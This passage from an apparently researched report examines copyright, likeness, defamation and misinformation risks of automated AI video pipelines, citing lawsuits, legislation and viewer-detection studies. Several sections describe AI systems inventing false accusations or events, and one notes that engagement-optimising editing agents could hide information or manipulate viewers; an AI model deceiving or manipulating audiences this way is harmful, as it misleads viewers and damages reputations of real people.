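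Midjourney also says the studios do what they are suing over. In a filing of 29 June 2026, it argued that if the studios train AI on other people's work, their conduct is "powerful evidence" that the industry considers such training fair use (Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*). It also accuses them of "unclean hands", a defense based on the claimant's own misconduct. A judge had already ordered the studios to produce some information about their use of AI, but rejected Midjourney's broader requests as irrelevant or privileged, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. Such evidence could help Midjourney defend its training, but it has less bearing on whether a generated Yoda copies the original character.

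Midjourney has also asked the court to narrow the case, relying on the Supreme Court's March 2026 decision in *Cox v. Sony*, which limited secondary liability for internet providers. In its reply of 25 August, Midjourney argued that the studios rely on unsupported conclusions and the conduct of third parties, according to MLex's summary, *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026).

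ByteDance launched the video generator Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, and clips of famous film characters soon spread on social media. Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures each sent a letter demanding that ByteDance stop infringing their copyrights. ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and was strengthening its protections, but gave no details. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major studios, then sent its first such letter to a major AI company and asked for more than general statements, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0*.

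The MPA argued that ByteDance, not its users, was to blame because the company had trained Seedance 2.0 on studio material without permission and released it without safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for "systemic infringement"* (2026).

In August 2026 the MPA announced an agreement with ByteDance on safeguards for Seedance and ByteDance's image generator, Seedream. It covers models offered through services including TikTok and the video editor CapCut, according to MLex's *ByteDance, US MPA agree AI safeguards to protect film, TV intellectual property* (2026). Those services may now refuse some requests for film characters. The agreement does not cover an operator running an open model on their own machine. Operators remain responsible for what they publish in both cases.

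### When the works are not similar enough

An infringement claim can fail even if the defendant used AI. A freelance artist accused the publisher Hachette of using AI to derive covers for Sandra Brown novels from his artwork. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports that a federal judge in New York dismissed the claims because the artist had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the covers. "For now" in the headline suggests that he may be able to try again.

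The studios have an easier comparison to make, because a judge can put a still from *Star Wars* beside a generated Chewbacca and see the same creature. An illustrator known for mood, palette or composition may recognize their influence in a picture without being able to point to any protected expression that the software took, because copyright doesn't protect a style. An operator is therefore much safer asking for a painterly thriller cover than for a named character, though a request for an artist's style can still return a close copy of a particular picture.

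### Operators who trained nothing

Most operators use models that somebody else trained, so claims about training are mainly a problem for the model provider, which copied the works. A federal judge in New York has refused to dismiss a proposed class action accusing the video company Runway of wrongfully scraping people's YouTube videos for training, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*. The accusation concerns how Runway got its training material, not the videos its customers made.

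Some judges have sided with AI companies on fair use in cases about text, where the models' output did not resemble the works they trained on. The lawyer James Lorin Silverberg told Grant that some of these decisions depended partly on a lack of proof that the training had harmed the market for the works. How a company obtained its copies can matter separately. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded books from pirate libraries.

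The law on training AI is still unsettled. In mid-2026, an appeal was pending over whether a legal research company unlawfully used material from its competitor Westlaw to build an AI tool, according to Law360's *6 Copyright Cases To Watch In The Second Half Of 2026* (2026).

A generated video can infringe copyright even if the model was trained lawfully. If a court held that training on *Star Wars* was fair use, an operator who published a generated Darth Vader would still need permission or a defense of their own. A video that resembled none of the training material would not normally infringe just because a court held the training unlawful, though the operator might lose access to the model.

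An operator who adapts an open model to a cartoon's style by training it on episodes has copied those episodes, and has to justify that copying as well as the finished videos.

### Parody, commentary and recaps

Fair use is the main US defense for a video that copies protected expression. Courts weigh the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original, how much the user took and the effect on the original's market.

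Parody has a strong claim to fair use because it has to evoke its target. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that 2 Live Crew's commercial parody of the song "Oh, Pretty Woman" could be fair use. The court asked whether an audience could reasonably perceive the parody, so a joke written by a model probably isn't disqualified just because no person intended it. But the new work has to comment on the original. In 2020 an appeals court rejected a fair-use defense for a book that placed *Star Trek* characters in the world of Dr. Seuss, because the book didn't comment on the Dr. Seuss work it borrowed. A generated video of Spider-Man presenting a cooking show may fail this test even if it is funny.

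Commentary can justify using long extracts. In 2017 a judge in New York ruled that a YouTube video by Ethan and Hila Klein mocking another creator's short film was fair use. The Kleins showed more than three minutes of the film, which lasted less than five and a half, but repeatedly stopped it to criticize what viewers had just seen. Their video was nearly 14 minutes long and wasn't a substitute for the original.

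Recap videos are riskier. In 1993 an appeals court held that a guidebook to *Twin Peaks*, which retold the plots of its episodes in detail, was not fair use. A recap that uses footage from the show copies even more. If a channel explains a film's whole plot while showing its best scenes, some viewers have a reason not to watch the film. A critic who uses three clips to discuss the ending has a much better defense.

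Automated editing makes fair use harder to establish. VideoAgent chooses footage that matches the narration, whether or not any criticism depends on it. If the narrator says that the ship sinks, the software may retrieve the sinking scene, which only illustrates the sentence. A human editor can consider whether the commentary needs the clip and end it once the point is made. Without instructions to do the same, the pipeline may use far more footage than the video's purpose justifies.

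EU copyright law has specific exceptions, including quotation for criticism or review, caricature, parody and pastiche, but no general fair-use defense. The Court of Justice has held that a parody must evoke an existing work, differ noticeably from it, and express humor or mockery. A recap channel that wins a fair-use case in the United States could therefore still lose in Europe.

### What infringing 12 works could cost

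In the United States, a rights holder can choose statutory damages, which don't require proof of financial loss. They usually range from $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, but the court can award up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was willful. Twelve ten-minute videos made with WeVisCut would cost less than $11 to produce. If together they infringed 12 registered works, the operator would face damages of $9,000 to $360,000, or as much as $1.8 million if the infringement was willful.

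Statutory damages are calculated per infringed work, not per video. One montage with clips from 12 films can infringe 12 works, while 12 videos that copy the same film infringe only one. To claim these damages, the owner generally must have registered the work before the infringement began, with a short grace period for newly published works. Otherwise, the owner can seek only their actual losses and the infringer's profits, which may be very little for a small channel.

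A court can reduce an award to $200 per work, or $2,400 for 12, if the operator proves that they didn't know and had no reason to believe they were infringing. This reduction is often unavailable when the published original carried a copyright notice. Courts treat reckless disregard of other people's rights as willful, even if the operator had no plan to steal. An operator who has never received a complaint may be able to argue that the first copied clip was an accident. Leaving the pipeline running without watching the videos would look much more reckless after several takedown notices about it.

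## What claims does a real person have when an automated video depicts them falsely?

Copyright protects the people who make footage rather than those who appear in it, so someone whose face, voice or name is used in an automated video has to rely on other laws. Using a person's face or voice without consent can be unlawful even if the video is flattering. Defamation is a separate wrong, which consists of publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation, whether or not their face appears.

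An operator can commit both wrongs by accident. Suppose the operator of a true-crime channel types in the name of an unsolved murder case. The software finds a report that police questioned a local plumber and released him, but it writes a script naming him as the killer. It then adds a photograph of another man with the same name and narrates the video in a voice cloned from an actor. The plumber and the man in the photograph may both be able to sue for defamation, and the actor may have a claim over the voice. A person watching the video before release could have questioned the word "killer", but probably wouldn't have spotted the wrong photograph or known where the voice came from.

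### The right of publicity

In the United States, the main protection for a face or voice is the right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their identity. It is state law, so its scope varies. The typical case involves an advertisement. In 1988 an appeals court held that Bette Midler could sue over a Ford commercial. She had turned the job down, so one of her former backing singers imitated her, and listeners thought the voice was Midler's.

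Synthetic voices raise the same issue. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued the company Lovo for selling clones of their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York let their claims under the state's civil rights law go ahead but dismissed most of their copyright and trademark claims. An operator who picks a narrator from a catalog of synthetic voices may not know that the voice was cloned from a real person.

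In California, a producer who doesn't know that a video resembles a real person may still face a claim. The state's statute covers only knowing uses of a living person's identity, but California courts also recognize an older claim that doesn't require knowledge. If a pipeline generates a salesman who happens to look like a famous actor, the actor could try the older claim. He would have to show that people recognize him, and a vague resemblance isn't enough.

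News, biography, satire and art have much more freedom to depict real people than advertising does. In 2018 a California court rejected Olivia de Havilland's claim over *Feud*, a television drama in which another actress played her without her permission. Selling advertising around a program doesn't make the program an advertisement, so an ordinary history or politics channel that runs ads has the same protection. The protection is weaker for works that simply reproduce a celebrity. When a video game let players use realistic avatars of the band No Doubt to perform songs the band hadn't agreed to, a California court held that the game hadn't transformed the musicians into anything new.

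### Digital-replica laws

The right of publicity doesn't fully cover realistic fakes in films, songs and online videos that don't advertise anything. Newer laws are meant to cover them by regulating digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made imitations of real people.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 makes people liable for publishing someone's voice or likeness when they know the person didn't authorize it. It covers simulated voices, and tools whose main purpose is making unauthorized imitations. California has taken a narrower approach for living performers. Since 2025, a contract there can't allow a digital replica to replace a performer's work unless it describes the intended uses in reasonable detail or a lawyer or union negotiated for the performer. This helps an actor who signed a vague contract, but not one whose face an operator took from the internet.

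The NO FAKES Act would create a national right. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 18 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), and sent a rewritten version to the full Senate on 24 June. It was not law at that point. Both versions in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) define a digital replica as a newly created, highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as a particular individual.

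As introduced in May, the bill would make an operator liable only if they knew that a replica was unauthorized or willfully avoided finding out. An operator who promptly removed the video after learning of it would also escape liability. Someone who never watched the video could therefore have a better defense than someone who watched and approved it. This would depend largely on whether courts treated a decision to skip human review as willful avoidance. They might not if a real person's face appeared unexpectedly in one video, but an operator who asked for celebrity interviews and then chose not to watch them would find it hard to defend that choice.

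Under that version, an individual would owe at least $5,000 per video, and a company that isn't an online service would owe at least $25,000. Labeling the video as AI-made would not be a defense. The committee later added a limit on liability for accidental resemblance. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation, this limit applies only if the real person isn't publicly recognized or their likeness has no commercial value. It would not apply to the actor who resembles the generated salesman.

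Denmark's government proposed a broader right in 2025, as an amendment to its copyright law. It would let anyone demand the removal of a realistic digital imitation of their face, body or voice published without their consent. The proposal has exceptions for satire and parody, and protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. Unlike the traditional American right, it would apply even if the person's identity wasn't used to sell something.

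### Intimate images

American law is strictest about sexual images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic fakes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child.

Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content must also remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. This duty applies even if the operator didn't know that a pipeline had produced a fake nude and so may not have committed the crime. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty. The act doesn't give victims a right to sue for damages, and it doesn't cover fakes that are merely embarrassing.

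Minnesota has gone further by banning "nudification" technology itself. A federal judge refused a request from Elon Musk's xAI to block the ban, citing the state's interest in protecting the public from sexualized images (Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*).

### The dead

OpenAI required consent before users of its Sora app could put a living person in a video, but let them depict historical figures. Within days of the app's launch in autumn 2025, users circulated videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and Robin Williams. Williams's daughter Zelda asked people to stop sending her videos of her father. After King's estate complained, OpenAI paused depictions of him and said that representatives of other recently deceased public figures could ask it to block those figures' likenesses. No court decided whether the videos were lawful.

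The families would have had no defamation claim, because US law generally doesn't allow one over statements made about someone after their death. They might have had a likeness claim, depending on the state. King lived in Georgia, whose supreme court ruled in 1982, in a case about plastic busts of him, that the right of publicity passes to a person's heirs. But a short satirical film has much stronger grounds for free-speech protection than merchandise like a bust.

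Williams lived in California, where the right lasts for 70 years after death. Since 2025, the state has also required consent for digital replicas of dead personalities in films, videos and sound recordings, with damages of at least $10,000. The exceptions include news, criticism, satire and parody, as well as documentary and biographical uses that don't create a false impression of being authentic recordings. An operator would probably need permission from Williams's estate to publish a fake new stand-up routine by him, but might not need it for a video mocking the trend for recreating dead comedians.

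Other estates have no such right. In 2012 an appeals court held that Marilyn Monroe's heirs had none, because her estate had earlier claimed that she was a New York resident, and New York law at the time ended the right at death.

As introduced, the NO FAKES Act would protect a dead person's likeness for ten years, with five-year renewals up to a total of 70 years if the estate kept using it publicly. This appears to exclude King, who died in 1968, and Williams, who died in 2014, because their first ten years ended before anyone could renew. According to Roll Call, the committee's changes include a registration procedure for people who died in the ten years before the bill becomes law. The introduced version would also keep state laws on digital replicas that existed on 2 January 2025, including California's, which had taken effect the day before.

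### The free-speech objection

Critics worry that broad likeness rights give people control over how others portray them. Politicians could use such a right against satirists, and celebrities against biographers. If de Havilland had won her lawsuit, for example, television producers might have needed permission from everyone they portrayed, and people with the most to hide would have been especially likely to refuse.

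Supporters reply that the NO FAKES Act is much narrower. It covers only highly realistic replicas, so it wouldn't have applied to an actress playing de Havilland. The bill as introduced also excludes news, commentary, satire, parody, and documentary and biographical portrayals, even with some fictionalization. A biographical film loses this exclusion if it gives the false impression that it is an authentic recording of the person. Unlike someone watching an actor play a senator, someone watching a replica may not know that the senator never spoke those lines.

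This reply is persuasive about the right itself, but less so about how platforms would enforce it. A platform could owe up to $750,000 per work for failing to make a good-faith effort to comply, but the bill sets no comparable penalty for removing a lawful parody. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology industry group, told Roll Call that the bill would encourage platforms to remove too much. Senators from both parties, including Mike Lee and Alex Padilla, wanted further changes to protect speech or adjust the duties on platforms. YouTube and TikTok, which would have to process the complaints, support the bill.

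Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, points out that someone whose video is removed could object much as they can to a copyright takedown, with a 14-day wait before the platform restores it. But the bill as introduced requires the objector to sign in person before a notary, while the complainant can sign electronically. Knowingly false statements would cost either side at least $25,000. A studio can easily meet the notary requirement, but a teenager who made a parody may give up. Letting people object electronically would remove much of this problem without weakening the right.

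### What counts as defamation

To win a defamation case, a person generally has to show that the defendant published a false statement about them to someone else, that the statement was damaging to their reputation, and that the defendant was at fault. In many cases they must also prove that the statement harmed them. An accurate report that police questioned the plumber isn't defamatory, even if it embarrasses him, but falsely calling him the killer is.

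A person can have a claim even if the video doesn't name them. In 1982 an appeals court let Ruby Clark sue the broadcaster ABC over a documentary about prostitution that showed her walking down a street. The narration didn't mention her, but viewers could have taken her for a prostitute. VideoAgent could create the same kind of false impression, because it doesn't check what its choice of footage implies about the people in it.

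Obvious jokes are generally safe from libel claims. AEI, a think tank, describes how the preacher Jerry Falwell sued *Hustler* over a parody advertisement about him having sex with his mother. The jury rejected his libel claim because no reasonable reader would have taken the parody as fact. A realistic video with a calm narrator is much easier to believe, even if the model that wrote the script was imitating satire.

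A false depiction that doesn't damage someone's reputation may still support a claim for false light, which covers highly offensive falsehoods about a person. An invented scene of a widow laughing at her husband's funeral could qualify. Some states don't recognize this claim.

### Fault when no person read the script

Private individuals usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the publisher didn't take reasonable care. Public figures must prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

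Actual malice is difficult to apply to an automated pipeline because it concerns what a person was thinking. The Supreme Court has held that recklessness requires serious doubts about whether the statement was true, and that failing to investigate isn't enough by itself. When a company publishes the video, the claimant has to prove the state of mind of the people responsible for publishing it. An operator who didn't know that the script accused a senator of bribery couldn't have doubted the accusation.

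But publishers can't protect themselves by deliberately avoiding the truth. In 1989 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against an Ohio newspaper that had, among other failings, not listened to a tape that could have disproved its story. An operator is in a similar position if they leave a video up after the senator sends proof that it is false, or turn off script review because it keeps finding false accusations. Still, a public figure will probably lose a suit over the first false video unless the operator asked for the accusation or had clear warning that the pipeline was inventing such accusations.

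The plumber has a better chance, because he only has to show that a reasonable publisher would have taken more care. Nobody checked whether the police had charged him before the channel called him a murderer. The operator might reply that automated channels don't normally make such checks. A court would then have to decide whether to compare the channel with other automated channels or with broadcasters. Comparing it only with other automated channels would let a careless industry set its own standard, so broadcasters seem the fairer comparison, at least for accusations of serious crime.

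### The AI cases so far

In the best-known decision, *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely replied that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Riehl found within about 90 minutes that this was wrong and didn't publish it.

The court gave several reasons, which Goldman quotes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Riehl had seen repeated warnings about errors, so a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. Walters had no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently, and the court refused to treat OpenAI as negligent merely for knowing that its model could make mistakes. Walters was also a public figure who couldn't prove actual malice, and he admitted he had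 suffered no actual damages.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has done better so far. He sued Meta in April 2025 over a chatbot's false claim that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol, and the two sides settled that August. In October he sued Google over 22 statements by its AI, including that he had been accused of raping a minor.

Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* on 24 July 2026. Starbuck alleges that he wrote to Google's legal department twice before the AI made any of the 22 statements. If those letters identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible, Google's failure to act could be evidence of actual malice. At this stage, Delaware's courts ask only whether a claim is possible, so the ruling doesn't mean that Google defamed him.

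Parts of the complaint seem weakly supported. Starbuck's figure of 2,843,917 people who received false statements came from Google's AI, as did an "admission" that Google had engineered it to be biased against him. Adams accepted both as possible for now. But a chatbot that invents criminal records can also invent a number of users, so Starbuck will need Google's own records or witnesses to prove these points.

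Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have the strongest American case. It alleges that Google falsely reported, in the AI Overviews above its search results, that the state's attorney general had sued the company. It says that one customer canceled a $150,000 contract as a result, and estimates its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) points out that, unlike the claimants in some earlier cases, the company appears not to be a public figure and to have evidence of financial loss. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court, without ruling on the defamation claim, because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court.

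In Germany, a Munich court found Google directly responsible for AI Overviews that falsely linked two publishers to scams, and it issued a temporary injunction ordering Google to stop (UTS, 2026). Google had argued that the content wasn't its own. It had also left the claims uncorrected after the publishers sent a formal demand (ASIS International, 2026). Google is challenging the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

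### From chatbots to video

These cases concern text, and the defendants are companies that built the AI. A person defamed by an automated video would usually sue the operator, who chose to publish it. The platform may have legal immunity for what its users post, and the model provider's liability is a separate question.

Several of the arguments that helped OpenAI would be much weaker for an operator. Riehl was one reader who knew that ChatGPT made things up, while a video may reach thousands of people who know nothing about how it was made. From a "made with AI" label, viewers can learn that the pictures may be artificial, but not that the accusation in the narration may be false. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects the harder cases to involve wider circulation and more serious damage to reputation. Wide circulation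 also matters in England, where claimants have to show serious harm to their reputation.

Publication is also easier to prove for a video than for a chatbot's answer. A chatbot may give each user a different answer, so Starbuck may struggle to find people who saw the exact statements he is suing over. Everyone who watches a video to the end sees the same accusation, and the platform counts the views.

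The actual malice rule applies to video with little change, and it favors operators who don't review their videos. OpenAI won partly by showing how much work it had done to reduce errors. An operator with no checks can't make that argument, but a public figure must still prove actual malice. The most useful step for a public figure is therefore to send the operator a detailed complaint, with evidence, as soon as the video appears, because the operator can then no longer claim not to have known what the video said.

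## How does automated video misrepresent events, and do viewers believe it?

An automated video can misrepresent an event without defaming anyone or containing any fake pictures. The script may be wrong, the footage may show a different event, or the editing may falsely suggest that one thing caused another. When the pictures are fake, viewers often can't tell. In recent tests, they correctly identified short, silent clips as real or AI-generated about 60 to 64 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Even so, AI video doesn't seem to change people's minds much more than text that makes the same claim.

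### How the distortion happens

Errors can start in the script. A language model asked for a video about the Great Fire of London might write that the authorities hanged the baker in whose shop the fire began, when they actually hanged a French watchmaker who had falsely confessed to starting it. The mistake is plausible, and the rest of the pipeline will illustrate it in as much detail as it would a true event.

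Automated script checks don't necessarily look for this kind of mistake. *MAViS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a short prompt into a long video. Three agents review the script, checking how the story divides into shots, how much action each shot contains, and whether the pace and tone suit the request. None is assigned to check facts. That is reasonable for a system designed for fiction, but an operator could give a similar system a news topic.

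Generated footage can mislead even when the script is accurate, because viewers may take it as a record of what happened. After the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, YouTube channels dramatized the event with AI-generated footage, according to the Digital Forensic Research Lab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026). Viewers could correctly learn that he was captured, but the invented scenes could leave them with a false memory of whether anyone resisted.

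Real footage causes a different problem when it doesn't show what the narrator is describing. Zhou and colleagues' VideoAgent uses the closest match to the script in its library, however poor. If the script describes a flood in one town and the library only has footage of a flood in another, the software will probably use the footage of the other town, making the video false even if the narration and the clip are each accurate.

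Editing can also mislead by changing the order of events. In 2007 the BBC apologized to Queen Elizabeth II for a trailer that seemed to show her storming out of a photo session, when she had actually been walking in. Automated systems can make similar mistakes for purely technical reasons. Video generators have trouble keeping a background the same from one shot to the next, so MAViS's script guidelines advise against consecutive shots in the same place and suggest inserting close-ups of hands or props. These close-ups are harmless in a drama, but in a reconstruction of a trial, a close-up of the defendant's hands could look like a sign of guilt.

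Finally, operators may favor whichever videos draw the most viewers. Nath, Ferres and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Agentic Video Editing Across Levels of Complexity and Creativity*, built automated editors for the media company Bertelsmann and compared their trailers with their plot summaries. AI judges unanimously chose the trailers when asked which they would rather click on, but a language model scored higher on a quiz about each episode after a summary than after a trailer. That is a success for a trailer, which should hold back the plot. A news channel that chose its videos by clicks alone would have the same incentive to entice viewers instead of informing them. The test covered only five episodes of one drama series, and no human viewers took part in the comparison.

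If the more dramatic version of a story gets more views, and a channel's operator makes more of whatever gets views, the channel will become less accurate over time, even if the operator doesn't prefer falsehood.

### Error, deception and manipulation

A false statement in an automated video is deception if someone means viewers to believe it, and an error if nobody does. For example, a model might invent an attack on a port. That is an error if the operator never notices, but it becomes deception if the operator finds out and leaves the video up for the views.

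Manipulation influences people by bypassing their judgment. A video can manipulate viewers without saying anything false, for example by using alarming music and a countdown to make them too anxious to ask whether a threat is real. An honest mistake about a date misinforms viewers without manipulating them. Emotional editing is not always manipulative, since footage of a famine may upset viewers and also give them a good reason to donate. It is often hard to tell whether a video is manipulative.

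This definition concerns how the influence works, so it doesn't require intent. A pipeline that keeps whichever opening holds viewers longest could arrive at a manipulative technique by trial and error. Nath and colleagues warn that trailer-editing agents could hide information or misdirect viewers.

### How errors accumulate

A long chain of steps can be unreliable even if each step rarely fails. The trailer system built by Nath and colleagues has a 24-step workflow. If each step has a probability *p* of being right and errors are independent, the probability that all *n* steps are right is *pⁿ*. With 24 steps, about 62 percent of videos would be free of error if each step were right 98 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent at 99 percent per step and 29 percent at 95 percent.

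The 98 percent figure is an assumption. Nath and colleagues mention cascading errors as a risk but didn't study them systematically. The estimate also depends on what counts as a step. The same workflow made 52 calls to outside models and tools, and if each were right 98 percent of the time, only 35 percent of runs would be free of error.

The model's weakest assumption is that errors are independent. The trailer system works from written descriptions of the footage rather than the footage itself, so one wrong description can cause errors in several later steps. When errors cluster like this, more videos have no errors, but the flawed ones have more. Checks can catch mistakes along the way, and the trailer workflow included eight evaluations of its own work. The calculation also treats all errors alike, so a cut that comes half a second late counts the same as a false accusation of murder.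 The 62 percent figure therefore shows only how quickly small error rates add up, not how many automated videos are accurate.

### Documented cases

In August 2024, readers began asking *The Denver Post* why it had never covered a gruesome murder in Littleton, Colorado, that they had heard about in a video on the YouTube channel True Crime Case Files. Elizabeth Hernandez, a reporter at the paper, called law enforcement officials and confirmed that the murder had never happened, according to 404 Media's *A ‘True Crime’ Documentary Series Has Millions of Views*. The Star's *A 'true crime' video about a man’s 'secret affair'* (2024) reported that the video had nearly two million views and 8,000 comments by the end of that month.

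*The biggest plot twist in a viral 'true crime' story?* (Larson, 2025) describes a YouTube channel with more than 150 videos about invented crimes. Its creator, whom Larson calls John, had started with parodies of romantic films that he labeled as AI-made, but the most popular got perhaps 20 views. He then switched to murders, dropped the label and earned enough to live on, until YouTube deleted the channel in early 2025.

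John calls his work a "vegan alternative" to true crime, because no real victim suffers for it. He has a point about the genre. Charlie Shunick, whose sister was murdered in 2012, told Larson that real true-crime stories can hurt victims' families all over again. But she was furious about the fake ones, because families already struggle to get police and press attention for real missing-person cases. John could have told viewers that his stories were fiction and still avoided using real victims.

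According to Futurism, a technology news site, John wrote about half of each script himself and ChatGPT wrote the rest. He knew the stories were false and wanted them to pass as true, so human review would not have prevented the deception. Other accounts have since copied the idea, and Luck's *AI adds cruel twist to 'true crime' genre* describes creators who also distort real cases with AI-generated sound and pictures.

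Amazon had no such motive when it misdescribed *Fallout*, its own television series. In November 2025 it announced AI-made video recaps of earlier seasons. In December, days before the second season of *Fallout* began, it withdrew the show's first-season recap because fans had noticed serious mistakes, according to TheWrap's *Amazon Puts Error-Riddled AI ‘Fallout’ Recap Back in the Vault*. The technology site Thurrott reports that the recap placed flashbacks from 2077 in the 1950s. It also had the bounty hunter Cooper offer the heroine, Lucy, a choice between dying and joining him.

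The wrong date is understandable because the show's future America looks like the 1950s. The other mistake is worse because it presents something closer to an invitation as a threat, which changes why Lucy leaves with him. Fans caught both errors because they had seen the show, but someone who watched the recap instead of the first season would have had little reason to doubt it.

The best-documented recent case concerns the war in Ukraine. On 2 January 2026 a YouTube channel called Expert News falsely reported that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. DFRLab traced the channel to a network of 26 through duplicated videos, matching thumbnails, and pauses in posting that began and ended together. The channels mixed accurate news summaries with invented events, including strikes on military sites in the Polish city of Rzeszów, and presented both in the same neutral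 tone.

On at least one channel, the video descriptions still contained a language model's suggestions for further edits. Anyone who read the descriptions before publication would probably have deleted these suggestions, so this is good evidence that nobody read them. Of the cases here, this network comes closest to full automation.

The 26 channels had nearly two million subscribers and more than 1.8 billion lifetime views, but the view count overstates the audience for the false stories. One channel accounts for over a billion of the views, and many videos described real events. Some accounts are much older than the network's AI videos (the oldest dates from 2007), so some views may come from unrelated material.

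DFRLab doesn't name an operator, and the motive is uncertain. Several channels switched from covering Armenia and Azerbaijan to covering Ukraine at about the same time, and some later turned to Iran. DFRLab considers this consistent with testing which subjects drew the most engagement. An operator who only wanted views could have published the Mykolaiv story with no interest in who was winning the war.

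### Can viewers tell?

Viewers find videos from some of the newest generators very hard to detect. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed people silent five-second clips of a single person speaking, as in an interview or an official statement. The estimated 118 participants were volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. They correctly identified 76.0 percent of the real clips but only 52.6 percent of the generated ones. On two older collections, mostly of manipulated faces and talking heads, they correctly identified 74.5 and 69.8 percent of the fakes.

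Participants' ability to recognize generated clips varied widely by generator. They recognized 76.5 percent of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 but 58.5 percent of those from Kling 3.0, the generator that *One Sentence, One Drama* used. They did worst on clips that LTX 2.3, an open model from Lightricks, had made from the opening frame of a real video. They called only 25.2 percent of these clips fake, hardly more than the 24 percent of real clips they called fake. Each of these figures is based on only about 100 to 130 answers, and longer clips with sound might have given people more clues.

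In *Sure Enough to Share?*, a larger study using everyday scenes, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 973 American adults to judge whether silent clips were real or AI-generated. Each participant saw 18 clips, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5 percent of the time, with similar accuracy for real and AI clips. The researchers had screened the AI clips for realism, so these clips were probably harder to spot than typical ones.

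Many participants overestimated their accuracy. The least accurate quarter got 45 percent of the clips right, which is worse than guessing, but on average felt 62 percent certain of their answers. Overconfident participants also said they were more likely to share the videos. An increase of one standard deviation in overconfidence was associated with an increase of about a third of a point, on a seven-point scale, in how likely they said they were to share. This correlation is modest and is based on what people said they would share, not what they did share.

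Advice about what to look for may go out of date quickly. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), an earlier test with 87 people, found that viewers caught 79 percent of clips made by animating a still picture with an earlier Lightricks model, but only 43 percent of clips that Veo 3 had made from text. In *DF26*, animated stills from the newer Lightricks model were the hardest to catch. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different subjects and *Synthetic Realities* had only six clips for each technique, but someone who learned in 2025 that animated stills look fake might do badly in 2026.

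*Real or Synthetic?* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. Its 36 participants reliably distinguished AI-generated clips from real ones, and did best when they could see the picture. But they chose between two clips in each trial, which is easier than judging one clip alone, and social media users rarely have a genuine version for comparison.

The people in all these tests knew that some of the clips were fake. In *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026) instead told 632 Americans that they were taking part in a study of how people form opinions. Each person watched one political video, and the researchers revealed only afterwards that it might be AI-generated. Among those who saw a deepfake, 16.4 percent identified it and 58.7 percent thought it was real. The first figure is low partly because participants could answer "unsure", which the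 other tests didn't allow. But across real and fake videos together, 19.3 percent of answers were "deepfake", so participants were slightly more likely to label a real video a deepfake than to identify an actual one.

### Does it change what they believe?

People can mistake a video for real and still not believe what it says. Amacher and colleagues also tested whether videos persuaded people. Participants said how they would vote on a fictional housing measure before and after watching real or AI-generated speakers argue for or against it. The researchers found no significant difference between the effects of the real and fake videos and concluded that deepfakes influenced opinions just as effectively.

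This conclusion is too strong. Every participant saw a video, so there is no way to tell how much their answers would have changed without one. The researchers also measured only the size of each change, not its direction, so someone the video put off counted the same as someone it persuaded. The result could mean that both kinds of video were equally persuasive, or that neither had much effect.

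Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments for *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In one, participants watched John Carter, a fictional local official, appear to confess to taking a bribe, then rated his guilt from -3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The average rating was 2.14 among those who saw a deepfake confession without any warning and 2.18 among those who saw an unaltered video of an actor. In a control group, slot machine noise covered the incriminating words, and the average was -0.29.

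That is a very large effect, and some of it remained even when participants knew the video was fake. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports two further experiments in which a fake video of a witness making an accusation also affected judgments of guilt. But the groups in the Carter experiment were small, at 34 to 48 people each, and participants knew almost nothing about him beyond the video. People usually know more about a politician they might vote for, and they may already have made up their minds.

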